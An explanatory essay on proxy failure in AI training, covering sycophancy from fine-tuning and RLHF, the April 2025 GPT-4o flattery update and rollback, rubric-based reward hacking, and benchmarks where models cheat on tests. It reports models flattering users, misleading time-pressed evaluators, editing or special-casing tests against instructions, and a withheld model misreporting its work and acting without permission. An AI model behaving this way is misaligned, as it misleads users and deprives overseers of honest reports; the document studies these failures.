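| Adopts opinions: SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
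| Adopts opinions: OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Adopts opinions: Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters in advice: SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Flatters in advice: OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Flatters in advice: Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increases came earlier, mostly when the models learned to imitate example answers. The examples were about as sycophantic as the preference data, and the models trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them. OLMo 3's opinion score rose most after preference training, during a stage that used automatically checkable rewards.

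This is the best evidence so far on which training stage makes models sycophantic, but it does not rule out human preferences as a cause. The models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers used direct methods such as DPO instead of a separate reward model. Leading companies' models, which had already been through preference training, wrote many of the example answers, so labellers' tastes could have entered through the examples. Yang and colleagues could not trace whether this happened, though one human preference dataset they checked was less sycophantic than either the examples or the preference data used in training.

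A reward that strongly favoured honest correction should also have removed existing sycophancy. In six of the nine comparisons, the score changed by no more than four points during preference training. At best, preference training did little to restore what earlier stages had lost.

Further problems can arise after training ends. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before each question, as a chatbot with a memory might, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points.

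### More convincing but no more correct

Developers could try to catch these losses by asking people to check the finished model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well this works by distinguishing three rewards: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and the automatic score used in training.

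In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right. The researchers trained one model for this task on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the other task, a model wrote a program and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. Here the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests each.

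| Measure | Passages, general reward | Passages, specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong options, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

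Nobody had trained the models to deceive. The evaluators had the same weaknesses as the people whose judgements had shaped the reward, so outputs that wrongly earned a high reward tended to fool the evaluators too. Multiplying the loss at each link would not account for this, because the errors are related. The experiment used small models that are now long out of date, and evaluators with more time or better tools would have caught more mistakes. But it is strong evidence that approval can rise without any improvement.

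### Written principles and AI judges

One response is to rely less on labellers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, guides training with a set of written principles. Claude 2's reward model learned harmlessness from an AI's judgements. More recent systems give an AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and use the judge's score directly as the training reward. This removes hurried human choices and often the separate reward model. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because it avoids inheriting labellers' biases.

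The judge has biases of its own, however. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models its score as

true quality + bias + noise

where the bias can include a taste for long or sycophantic answers. Reward hacking, in this account, begins when training increases the bias term instead of the quality. An early sign of it, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), came from models that wrote long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) reviews findings that models learn to satisfy the letter of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers falls, and proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts.

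Testing an LLM judge against human labels helps less than one might expect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers tuned on 15 software projects until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 projects, it matched them 51.9% of the time. Another judge favoured certain keywords, and an automatic optimiser exploited this by wrapping every explanation in stock phrases that contained them.

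Writing the rubric can also distort a good intention. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony had the judge reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

They then trained a small language model with each of 20 such rubrics, and with 20 others that prioritised the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%, and the first group's rate was higher for all 20 values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had selected values likely to cause trouble. Values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

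| Change to the chain | What it removes | What it adds or leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Training directly on comparisons | The separate reward model | Leaves labellers' biases and over-optimisation |
| AI judge with written principles | Labellers' choices, and sometimes the reward model | The judge's reading of the principles, and its biases |
| Rubrics written by an AI model | The work of writing criteria by hand | A translation from each value into criteria |
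| Example answers written by another model | Labellers' example answers | Whatever that model lost in its own training |

Written criteria have the advantage of being easier to inspect than a large set of comparisons. A developer can read the rubric for social harmony, see the instruction to avoid corrections, and delete that instruction before training begins. Finding the same preference among thousands of human choices requires an audit like those of Movva and colleagues or Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

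## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised whatever they told it, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Laboratory experiments on sycophancy isolate parts of the chain between what a user wants and what a model does. In this case one company designed the training reward, measured usage, set targets and chose which version to release.

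OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. OpenAI knew the most about its own training but was responding to public criticism, so the points where employees contradict it deserve attention.

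### An extra reward for a thumbs-up

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each one, engineers test many small changes to training separately and then combine them. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. The weight on each signal determines how much it affects the model.

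The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a click records only a user's immediate reaction to one answer. Someone who is told that a weak business plan is brilliant may click thumbs-up and discover the plan's flaws a year later, long after the click has become part of the training data. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

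In the second account, OpenAI added that the update had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. It believed that these changes and the new signal had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights. Employees similarly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

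Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. To illustrate how that can happen with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the total reward 0.2 points towards flattery. The model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and training penalizes drift from the starting model with β = 0.1.

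| Changes included | Honest answer's lead in reward | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| Any one | 0.3 | 5% |
| Any two | 0.1 | 27% |
| All three | −0.1 | 73% |

Any one of the changes alone leaves flattery uncommon, so a tester looking for better memory might not notice it. The three changes together make flattery the usual response, because training amplifies small differences in reward.

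### What the tests measured

Before each release, OpenAI tested the new model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and general conversation. It described these offline evaluations as a proxy for how useful the model is to users. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. The April update generally did well on the offline evaluations.

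None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work had not become part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so a method was available.

Engineers had trained many versions of the April model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they narrowed these down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then gave those to some users in an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different people. Four employees said users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

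This trial was a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI judged its A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the model had already trained on similar clicks. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, a model that learned to flatter will do well in the trial for the same reason it did well in training. Choosing the best performer from several versions also adds optimisation pressure, much as picking the highest-scoring of several answers does.

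The trial's averages could also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 100,000 users would include about 70 of them. If the update harmed all 70 and they all quit, the share of users who return would fall by 0.07 percentage points, and a one-point gain among everyone else would outweigh that. If the flattery made them more attached to ChatGPT, they might return more often and improve the result. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

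### The testers who thought it felt off

People at OpenAI did notice the sycophancy. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talks to each new version before its release in what staff call a "vibe check". One member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

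OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal review. But if the three employees are right, staff had identified the problem by name before the release.

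OpenAI said it had to decide whether testers' subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back HH, an update with good test results. It released HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

The Model Behavior team could notice the loss because it read whole conversations and compared them with its own idea of a good answer. The other checks reduced the answers to scores, none of which measured flattery. Relying on judgement also weakened the team's position, because it had only an impression to set against favourable scores, and OpenAI's process did not yet treat personality as a reason to block a release. Instagram's wellbeing team had at least measured how few teenagers used its break reminder before managers declined to turn it on by default.

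A company cannot cancel a release whenever a tester feels uneasy. The weight the testers deserved depends partly on how often earlier doubts had proved justified, which OpenAI has not disclosed. But staff could have run a quick test to help judge the testers' impression, by giving HH and the existing model a few hundred bad plans and false beliefs and counting how often each model endorsed them.

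### Four days and an incomplete rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints followed immediately. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". When another said they felt like both a god and a prophet, ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful", according to a screenshot described by Fortune.

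Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Users liked HH in the trial but attacked it in public, possibly because a compliment is pleasant in private but looks ridiculous once people compare screenshots and find that the chatbot compliments everyone. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who were not a representative sample. Most users may still have preferred HH, so the outcry does not show that the trial measured their preferences incorrectly. Even if it measured them correctly, the trial may have been a bad guide to what was good for users.

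The rollback also left some of the problem in place. OpenAI told users that the restored version, which staff called GG, had more balanced behaviour. But GG dated from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Those gains were in the same model as the flattery, so going back far enough to remove the flattery would have removed them too.

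The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update, HH, cannot explain all these cases, because it was available for only a few days and Altman was already receiving strange emails in March from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. It is also uncertain how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

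### Usage targets and the training reward

OpenAI once paid little attention to usage. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, recalled that this was controversial because researchers wondered why it mattered whether people used their work. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

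OpenAI defends this measure. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it wrote that it did not judge success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. Less time in the product, it said, is often a sign that it worked. But it also tracked how often people came back, which it took as evidence that they found ChatGPT useful.

Mark Zuckerberg defended Instagram in a similar way, and the same objection applies, because people may also return to a chatbot that does them no good. Someone may come back every day for reassurance that they have discovered a secret law of physics, while a person who gets a clear answer to one question about a blood test may have no reason to return for months.

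OpenAI already had some evidence linking frequent use to harm. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. ChatGPT may not have caused these outcomes, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more. The safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions, but some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea was then set aside for months. OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025, after reports of severe effects on some users.

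The best account of how popularity affected training is the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), which draws on interviews with people who had worked on GPT-4o. Low (2025) reproduces it under the title *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on those choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization".

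Versions trained heavily in this way improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science or reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers to the same question. They also produced a large rise in daily active users, which one person who worked on the model called "a 'wow' bump". OpenAI displayed the rise on internal dashboards and celebrated it at staff meetings. According to people involved, this success led engineers to keep relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

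The evidence for a connection between company targets and the April training reward varies from link to link.

| Claim about the April 2025 update | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users' clicks were part of the training reward | OpenAI's own account |
| Daily return rates counted in HH's favour before release | Four employees, in Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| GPT-4o's popularity encouraged engineers to keep training on user signals | People who worked on the model, in Schechner and colleagues |
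| A usage target determined the weight on the thumbs-up signal | Inference only |

No document or named witness confirms the last claim, though it is plausible, and Fortune suggested at the time that the flattery probably resulted from optimising for engagement. Engineers may have added the clicks because they were plentiful and often useful for finding bad answers.

Even so, usage could have shaped the model without affecting the reward. Suppose a company trains five versions with no usage target in mind and releases the one that brings the most people back. If flattery brings people back, this selection favours it. The employees' account of how HH won therefore matters more than the missing evidence about the weights, because it describes a KPI influencing which model hundreds of millions of people received.

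Later evidence connects targets and training more directly, but it can't show what happened in April. In October 2025, Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Two months later, Altman wrote in another memo that the top priority for improving the model was "better use of user signals". One result he wanted from this was for the model to rank first on LM Arena.

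OpenAI had financial reasons to move quickly because it had committed up to $1.4 trillion to data centres and chips. It still missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

OpenAI says it has kept the risk under control. It told the Journal it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not become too powerful, and a spokeswoman said it balances feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. Training on more user feedback doesn't have to produce more flattery if other signals penalise flattery strongly enough.

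### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Under that policy, the Model Behavior team's objection could have been grounds for blocking the April update.

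OpenAI described GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, as "less effusively agreeable." Many users disliked it because they found it cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend. Altman responded by restoring GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The complaints showed that some people valued ChatGPT partly for its warmth. A company that removes flattery can also remove encouragement that helped someone, and it cannot tell the two apart by counting agreeable answers.

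The later measurements mostly concern people in distress. In October 2025 OpenAI reported a 65% reduction in responses that did not fully comply with its mental health guidelines. Researchers from Stanford University and the child advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to recognise harmful patterns across a long conversation. MIT researchers also found that GPT-5 had improved in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots. These results are encouraging, but a model that responds well to a crisis can still flatter users in other situations, for example by praising a hopeless business plan.

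Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in 2026 that a short profile of the user increases inappropriate agreement, which is more relevant to sycophancy itself. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Altman's December memo nevertheless called for more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and facts about the user.

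On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October. It wrote better than its predecessors and could complete harder tasks without help, but it did poorly in alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more deceptive than its predecessor, because it was not always honest about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

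The decision suggests that OpenAI's promise to block releases over behaviour had some effect. Researchers in 2026 could point to a decline in test results, whereas the testers in 2025 had only an impression. But neither report says that sycophancy was among Astra's faults. Customers who give a model work to do have an obvious reason to avoid one that misreports what it did, so OpenAI's commercial interests may have favoured the same decision as its safety tests. With HH the two conflicted, because users seemed to enjoy the fault. A stronger test of the promise would be whether OpenAI blocks a model that fails a sycophancy test after doing well in its user trial.

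### The states' allegations

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time using it. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks. The states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works.

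*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections," including parental controls and break reminders, that many other AI products lack. The company added that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

The claim that OpenAI designed its chatbot to be agreeable in order to hold people's attention goes further than the public evidence on the April update. OpenAI's accounts describe only its use of a flawed signal and its decision to overrule a warning. The lawsuits against Meta brought internal targets and emails into open court. If the cases against OpenAI do the same, records of how its engineers weighted the thumbs-up signal could show whether a usage target played any part.

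## Can a layer detect what was lost before it?

Members of OpenAI's Model Behavior team talked to the April 2025 update themselves and noticed that it flattered people, which the company's test scores and user trial had not shown. Most layers in a chain work only from such numbers, which limits what they can learn about the original value, however skilled their analysts are. Other evidence is often available within a layer, but the people who have it may have no reason to look at it or no power to act on it.

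### The information limit

The argument that a layer cannot recover what earlier layers lost has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Each layer works out its proxy from the proxy it received, perhaps with some random error.
2. A layer has no other evidence about the original value.
3. Processing a signal cannot add information about the signal's source.
4. Therefore, a later layer cannot know more about the value than an earlier one.

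The third premise is a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. If V is the value and X, Y and Z are successive proxies, it gives

I(V; X) ≥ I(V; Y) ≥ I(V; Z)

where I(V; X) is the amount, in bits, by which learning X reduces uncertainty about V.

Suppose a user is equally likely to be glad or sorry that they opened an app. Finding out which gives one bit of information. Each link passes the answer on but reverses it 10% of the time.

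| Links passed | Chance that the answer is still right | Information left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 bit |
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| 3 | 75.6% | 0.20 bits |

After three links the answer is still right about three times in four. But a blind guess would be right half the time, so only a fifth of the information is left.

An analyst who knows the error rate can correct for random errors in a total. If 60% of a million users are glad, about 55% will appear glad after three links. The analyst can work back to 60% from knowing that the links reversed 24.4% of the answers, but still can't tell which users are sorry.

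Omission is harder to correct. Two people might each watch 40 minutes of video a day, one glad of it and the other wishing they had gone to bed. If the app records only minutes watched, its data on the two are identical, and so is everything the company calculates from them, such as their contribution to advertising revenue or to the training reward. No statistical method can tell the two apart from that number alone. An analyst could still suspect that some viewers have regrets, because it's possible to know that the measure leaves out regret without knowing who feels it.

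### What behaviour reveals about preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a complete record of someone's behaviour doesn't reveal what they want unless the observer makes assumptions about how rational the person is. Real platforms therefore need such assumptions too, even though they record far more than minutes watched.

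They split a person into a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The result is a policy π, which is what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

An observer who knows a policy π perfectly still can't identify the reward function R from π alone. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. For example, several combinations of reward and planner could explain why a man watches videos until two every morning.

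| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To watch videos | Picks what he likes most |
| To avoid videos | Picks what he likes least |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine |
| To sleep | Keeps underestimating how long "one more" will take |

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, the first three explanations are about as simple as possible, because each adds very little to a description of the behaviour. They expect a realistic account of someone's wants and biases, like the fourth, to be longer. For every explanation, there is also another of similar length in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. These results are partly informal because they assume a "reasonable" programming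 language, and nobody has settled what that means.

People can work out what their friends want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they don't get from behaviour alone. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives an example: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and isn't enjoying it. A company that treats clicks as showing what users want has also made such an assumption, perhaps without noticing.

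Gorman and Armstrong also model a system that recommends one video a day. The chance that a user finishes a video is

e^(−a − b)

where a measures how far the video is from the user's preferences, and b how far its tricks, such as cliffhangers, are from the ones that work on this user. Watching it is worth 10 − 100a to the user, compared with doing something else. Two invented videos show how the chance of finishing and the value can part.

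| | Well-chosen documentary | Cliffhanger |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from preferences, a | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Distance from weaknesses, b | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Chance of finishing | 52% | 80% |
| Value to the user | +5 | −10 |

A system that maximises completed views recommends the cliffhanger. In simulations with 150 users and 1,000 videos to choose from each day, a system that had complete information about the users and maximised completions got them to finish 77% of the videos, but left them with an average value of about −2.4. A system that chose whatever each user would like best had a completion rate of only 46%, but an average value of about +3. The model assumes that tricks are worth nothing to users, so it can't show how large the conflict is on a real platform. It does show that complete information about what people want isn't enough, because the first system had it and still left users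 worse off.

Preferences are also hard to infer from people who are still discovering what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who sees such a person's choices but not how much the person enjoys them. They first assume that the person's choices improve until the average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero. The observer can then do well by predicting that the person wants whatever they chose last time. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how strong the preference is. Someone who settles on thrillers may choose the same films whether they like comedies slightly less or can't stand them.

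Strength can be measured under a different assumption, that people choose better options more often but sometimes pick worse ones, and that their idea of what they like becomes accurate over time. How often they choose each option then shows how much they like it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for one measure of error and conjecture it for two others. Both assumptions imply that people come to choose what is good for them. That doesn't fit someone who has regretted the same late nights for years, so the guarantees don't cover the users whose regret a platform most needs to detect.

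### Evidence from outside the chain

The argument's second premise fails if a layer has a side channel, which is evidence about the original value that does not pass through the links being checked. Suppose the layer with only 0.20 bits also surveys the users. The survey is right 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those in the chain. Together, the survey and the proxy provide 0.41 bits, more than the layer above had.

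The survey can also expose the loss. If every earlier link were perfect, the survey would still disagree with the proxy for 20% of users because of its own errors. Here it disagrees for 35%, so an analyst who knows how accurate the survey is can infer that something went wrong earlier. This works less well if the survey and the proxy share a source of error. For example, a survey that appears right after an exciting video may reach people before they start to regret watching it.

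Each side channel can reveal something different, and each can become another proxy once people have a reason to influence it.

| Side channel | What it can reveal | How it can become a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Regret and bad experiences that don't change behaviour | Staff choose the wording or timing that gives the best score |
| Health records | Illness, whatever the person spent or clicked | Hospitals list more diagnoses when diagnoses affect payment |
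| Complaints | Serious harm to a few people, or a problem nobody asked about | A firm makes it harder to complain, and the number falls |
| Unannounced audits | How people work when they haven't prepared | Staff learn what auditors look for and neglect the rest |
| Long-run experiments | Habits and harms that take months to develop | Managers judge the results by the KPI they were meant to check |
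| Knowledge of the purpose | Ways to raise the number that defeat its purpose | Managers turn the purpose into a checklist |

Gorman and Armstrong describe an experiment that compared clicks on links with people's ratings. Its researchers found what they called "negative engagement", in which people clicked more because they were having trouble finding what they wanted. A company that looked only at clicks would have mistaken this for interest.

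Several of the 20 commentaries published with John and colleagues' paper on proxy failure concern side channels. Robertson and colleagues propose that social media companies add an easily found button labelled "I don't want to see content like this". In their reply, John and colleagues like the idea but note that the button won't make money, so a company may not adopt it. Higgins and colleagues describe "proxy pruning", in which psychologists gradually drop the difficult checks on whether a test measures the trait it is meant to, and keep the score because it is easy to communicate. A firm can prune a side channel in the same way, starting with long interviews and ending up with an average rating out of five.

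Keeping the criteria vague may protect a side channel for a while. Haig, another commentator, suggests that students may strive harder for excellence when they don't know how their work will be judged, and points out that clear, objective criteria are easier to game. Unannounced audits have the same advantage, but only until people work out what the auditors check. John and colleagues also quote Bryar and Carr's management book about Amazon, which advises companies to assume that any metric will drift unless they regularly validate it by independent means.

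Sometimes people can notice a problem just by knowing what a number is for. A nurse who knows that the four-hour target was meant to shorten patients' waits can see, without new data, that keeping them outside in ambulances defeats its purpose, but someone told only to keep the figure under four hours may not. Moldoveanu argues in a commentary that agents generally see more of a task than their regulators do, and spend more time and thought on it. If so, the people best placed to notice a loss are often far below those with the power to correct it.

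### Language models given both the purpose and the test

Researchers can study this directly by giving a language model both a statement of purpose and a faulty proxy and seeing what it does. In programming, the statement of purpose is a written description of what the code should do, and the proxy is a set of automated tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for standard programming tasks so that they contradicted the descriptions. In one task, the right answer is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3.

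The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model could therefore pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the larger software tasks in which a single expected result had changed, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the result needed to pass it.

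On one set of simpler tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a looser prompt but 1% of the time with a strict one. On larger tasks with contradictory tests, it still cheated 54% of the time with the strict prompt. When Zhong and colleagues gave it a way to flag the problem for a human and end the task, its cheating rate fell to 9%. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. GPT-5 could probably recognise many of the conflicts it had been working around, but it may have raised some flags as an easy way to end the task after several failed attempts.

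Newer models have not solved the problem. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports a cheating rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper's system looks for conflicts between the description of a task and its tests before a model starts work. One AI agent reads the description and the existing code, and writes a formal version of what the program should do. It does not see the tests, so its reading of the purpose stays independent of the proxy. A second agent translates the tests, and a third connects the two versions. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, can then verify that a program with the intended behaviour would fail a test.

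They compared this with asking GPT-5.6 Sol to judge each task directly, taking the majority verdict of five attempts.

| Verdict | Direct judgement | SpecGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tests: conflict | 60.2% | 57.0% |
| Altered tests: no conflict | 39.8% | 8.1% |
| Altered tests: inconclusive | 0% | 34.9% |
| Original tests: conflict (false alarm) | 2.3% | 6.0% |

SpecGuard found slightly fewer conflicts with this model, though it found 72.8% with Claude Fable 5. Its main advantage was that it seldom approved a faulty task. When it couldn't settle the question, it returned "inconclusive", which is the right answer if the description doesn't specify the behavior being tested. It also found nine of 22 real conflicts collected from recent software projects.

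SpecGuard treats the description as the definition of what the program should do, so it checks only whether the tests match the description. If a customer wanted software that blind people could use and nobody wrote that down, the tests could still match the description, and SpecGuard would miss the omission.

A layer that passes on results without the reasoning behind them makes monitoring harder for the next layer, because it removes evidence that layer could have used. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) cites tests in which AI judges had to identify runs where an agent had earned its reward by exploiting the task. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, the judges caught 62% of the exploits when they could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when they saw only its actions and their results.

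### The proxy cascade

John and colleagues argue that pressure from above can restrain failures even if nobody identifies what was lost. They call this the proxy cascade. In their example of a sales company, calls that are too short reduce revenue, which gives the department's managers a reason to intervene. If the department inflates its revenue figures with an accounting trick, profit suffers, which gives senior management a reason to intervene. If nobody intervenes, the company may go bankrupt. They therefore describe market selection as a "hard constraint" on proxy failure within a business.

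They contrast this with an apocryphal story about a Soviet nail factory. When the authorities rewarded it for the number of nails, it made millions of flimsy ones, and when they rewarded it for weight, it made a single enormous nail. In a market, customers would have refused to buy either.

This is a good argument about profit. But bankruptcy punishes lost profit, which need not come from lost value to users.

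| Failure | Effect on profit | Effect on the people served | Does market selection correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salespeople rush useful calls | Falls | Worse off | Yes, if rivals do better |
| An app keeps people watching videos they regret | Rises | Worse off | No, it rewards the failure |
| A firm drops a feature that a few disabled customers rely on | Hardly changes | A few much worse off | Probably not |
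| A factory pollutes a river | Rises if pollution is free | Neighbours worse off | No |

John and colleagues accept much of this. They discuss harm to people outside a transaction and suggest that a measure such as a carbon dioxide tax could bring the missing cost into prices. In their reply to the commentaries, they write that profit should arguably be subordinate to the goals of individuals.

Even when a failure reduces profit, the correction can be slow. John and colleagues note that a market may not have had time to respond to a new way of gaming a metric, and that firms can survive wasteful practices if competition is weak. They also give the example of the club-winged manakin, a bird whose males win mates with modified wings that may have made the species less likely to survive. Selection might eventually correct this through extinction, but that would be too late to help the birds.

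Bartlett objects in his commentary that John and colleagues give selection too much credit. They reply that a company that stays unprofitable for too long will go bankrupt, whatever its KPIs show. That is true, but bankruptcy only removes a bad proxy. Somebody still has to invent a better one, and a new firm that needs the same advertising revenue may choose the same metric.

### When the layer above benefits from the failure

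A higher level can also exploit a failure at a lower one, which John and colleagues call proxy appropriation. Dieters do this when they use aspartame to trigger their sweet taste receptors without eating sugar.

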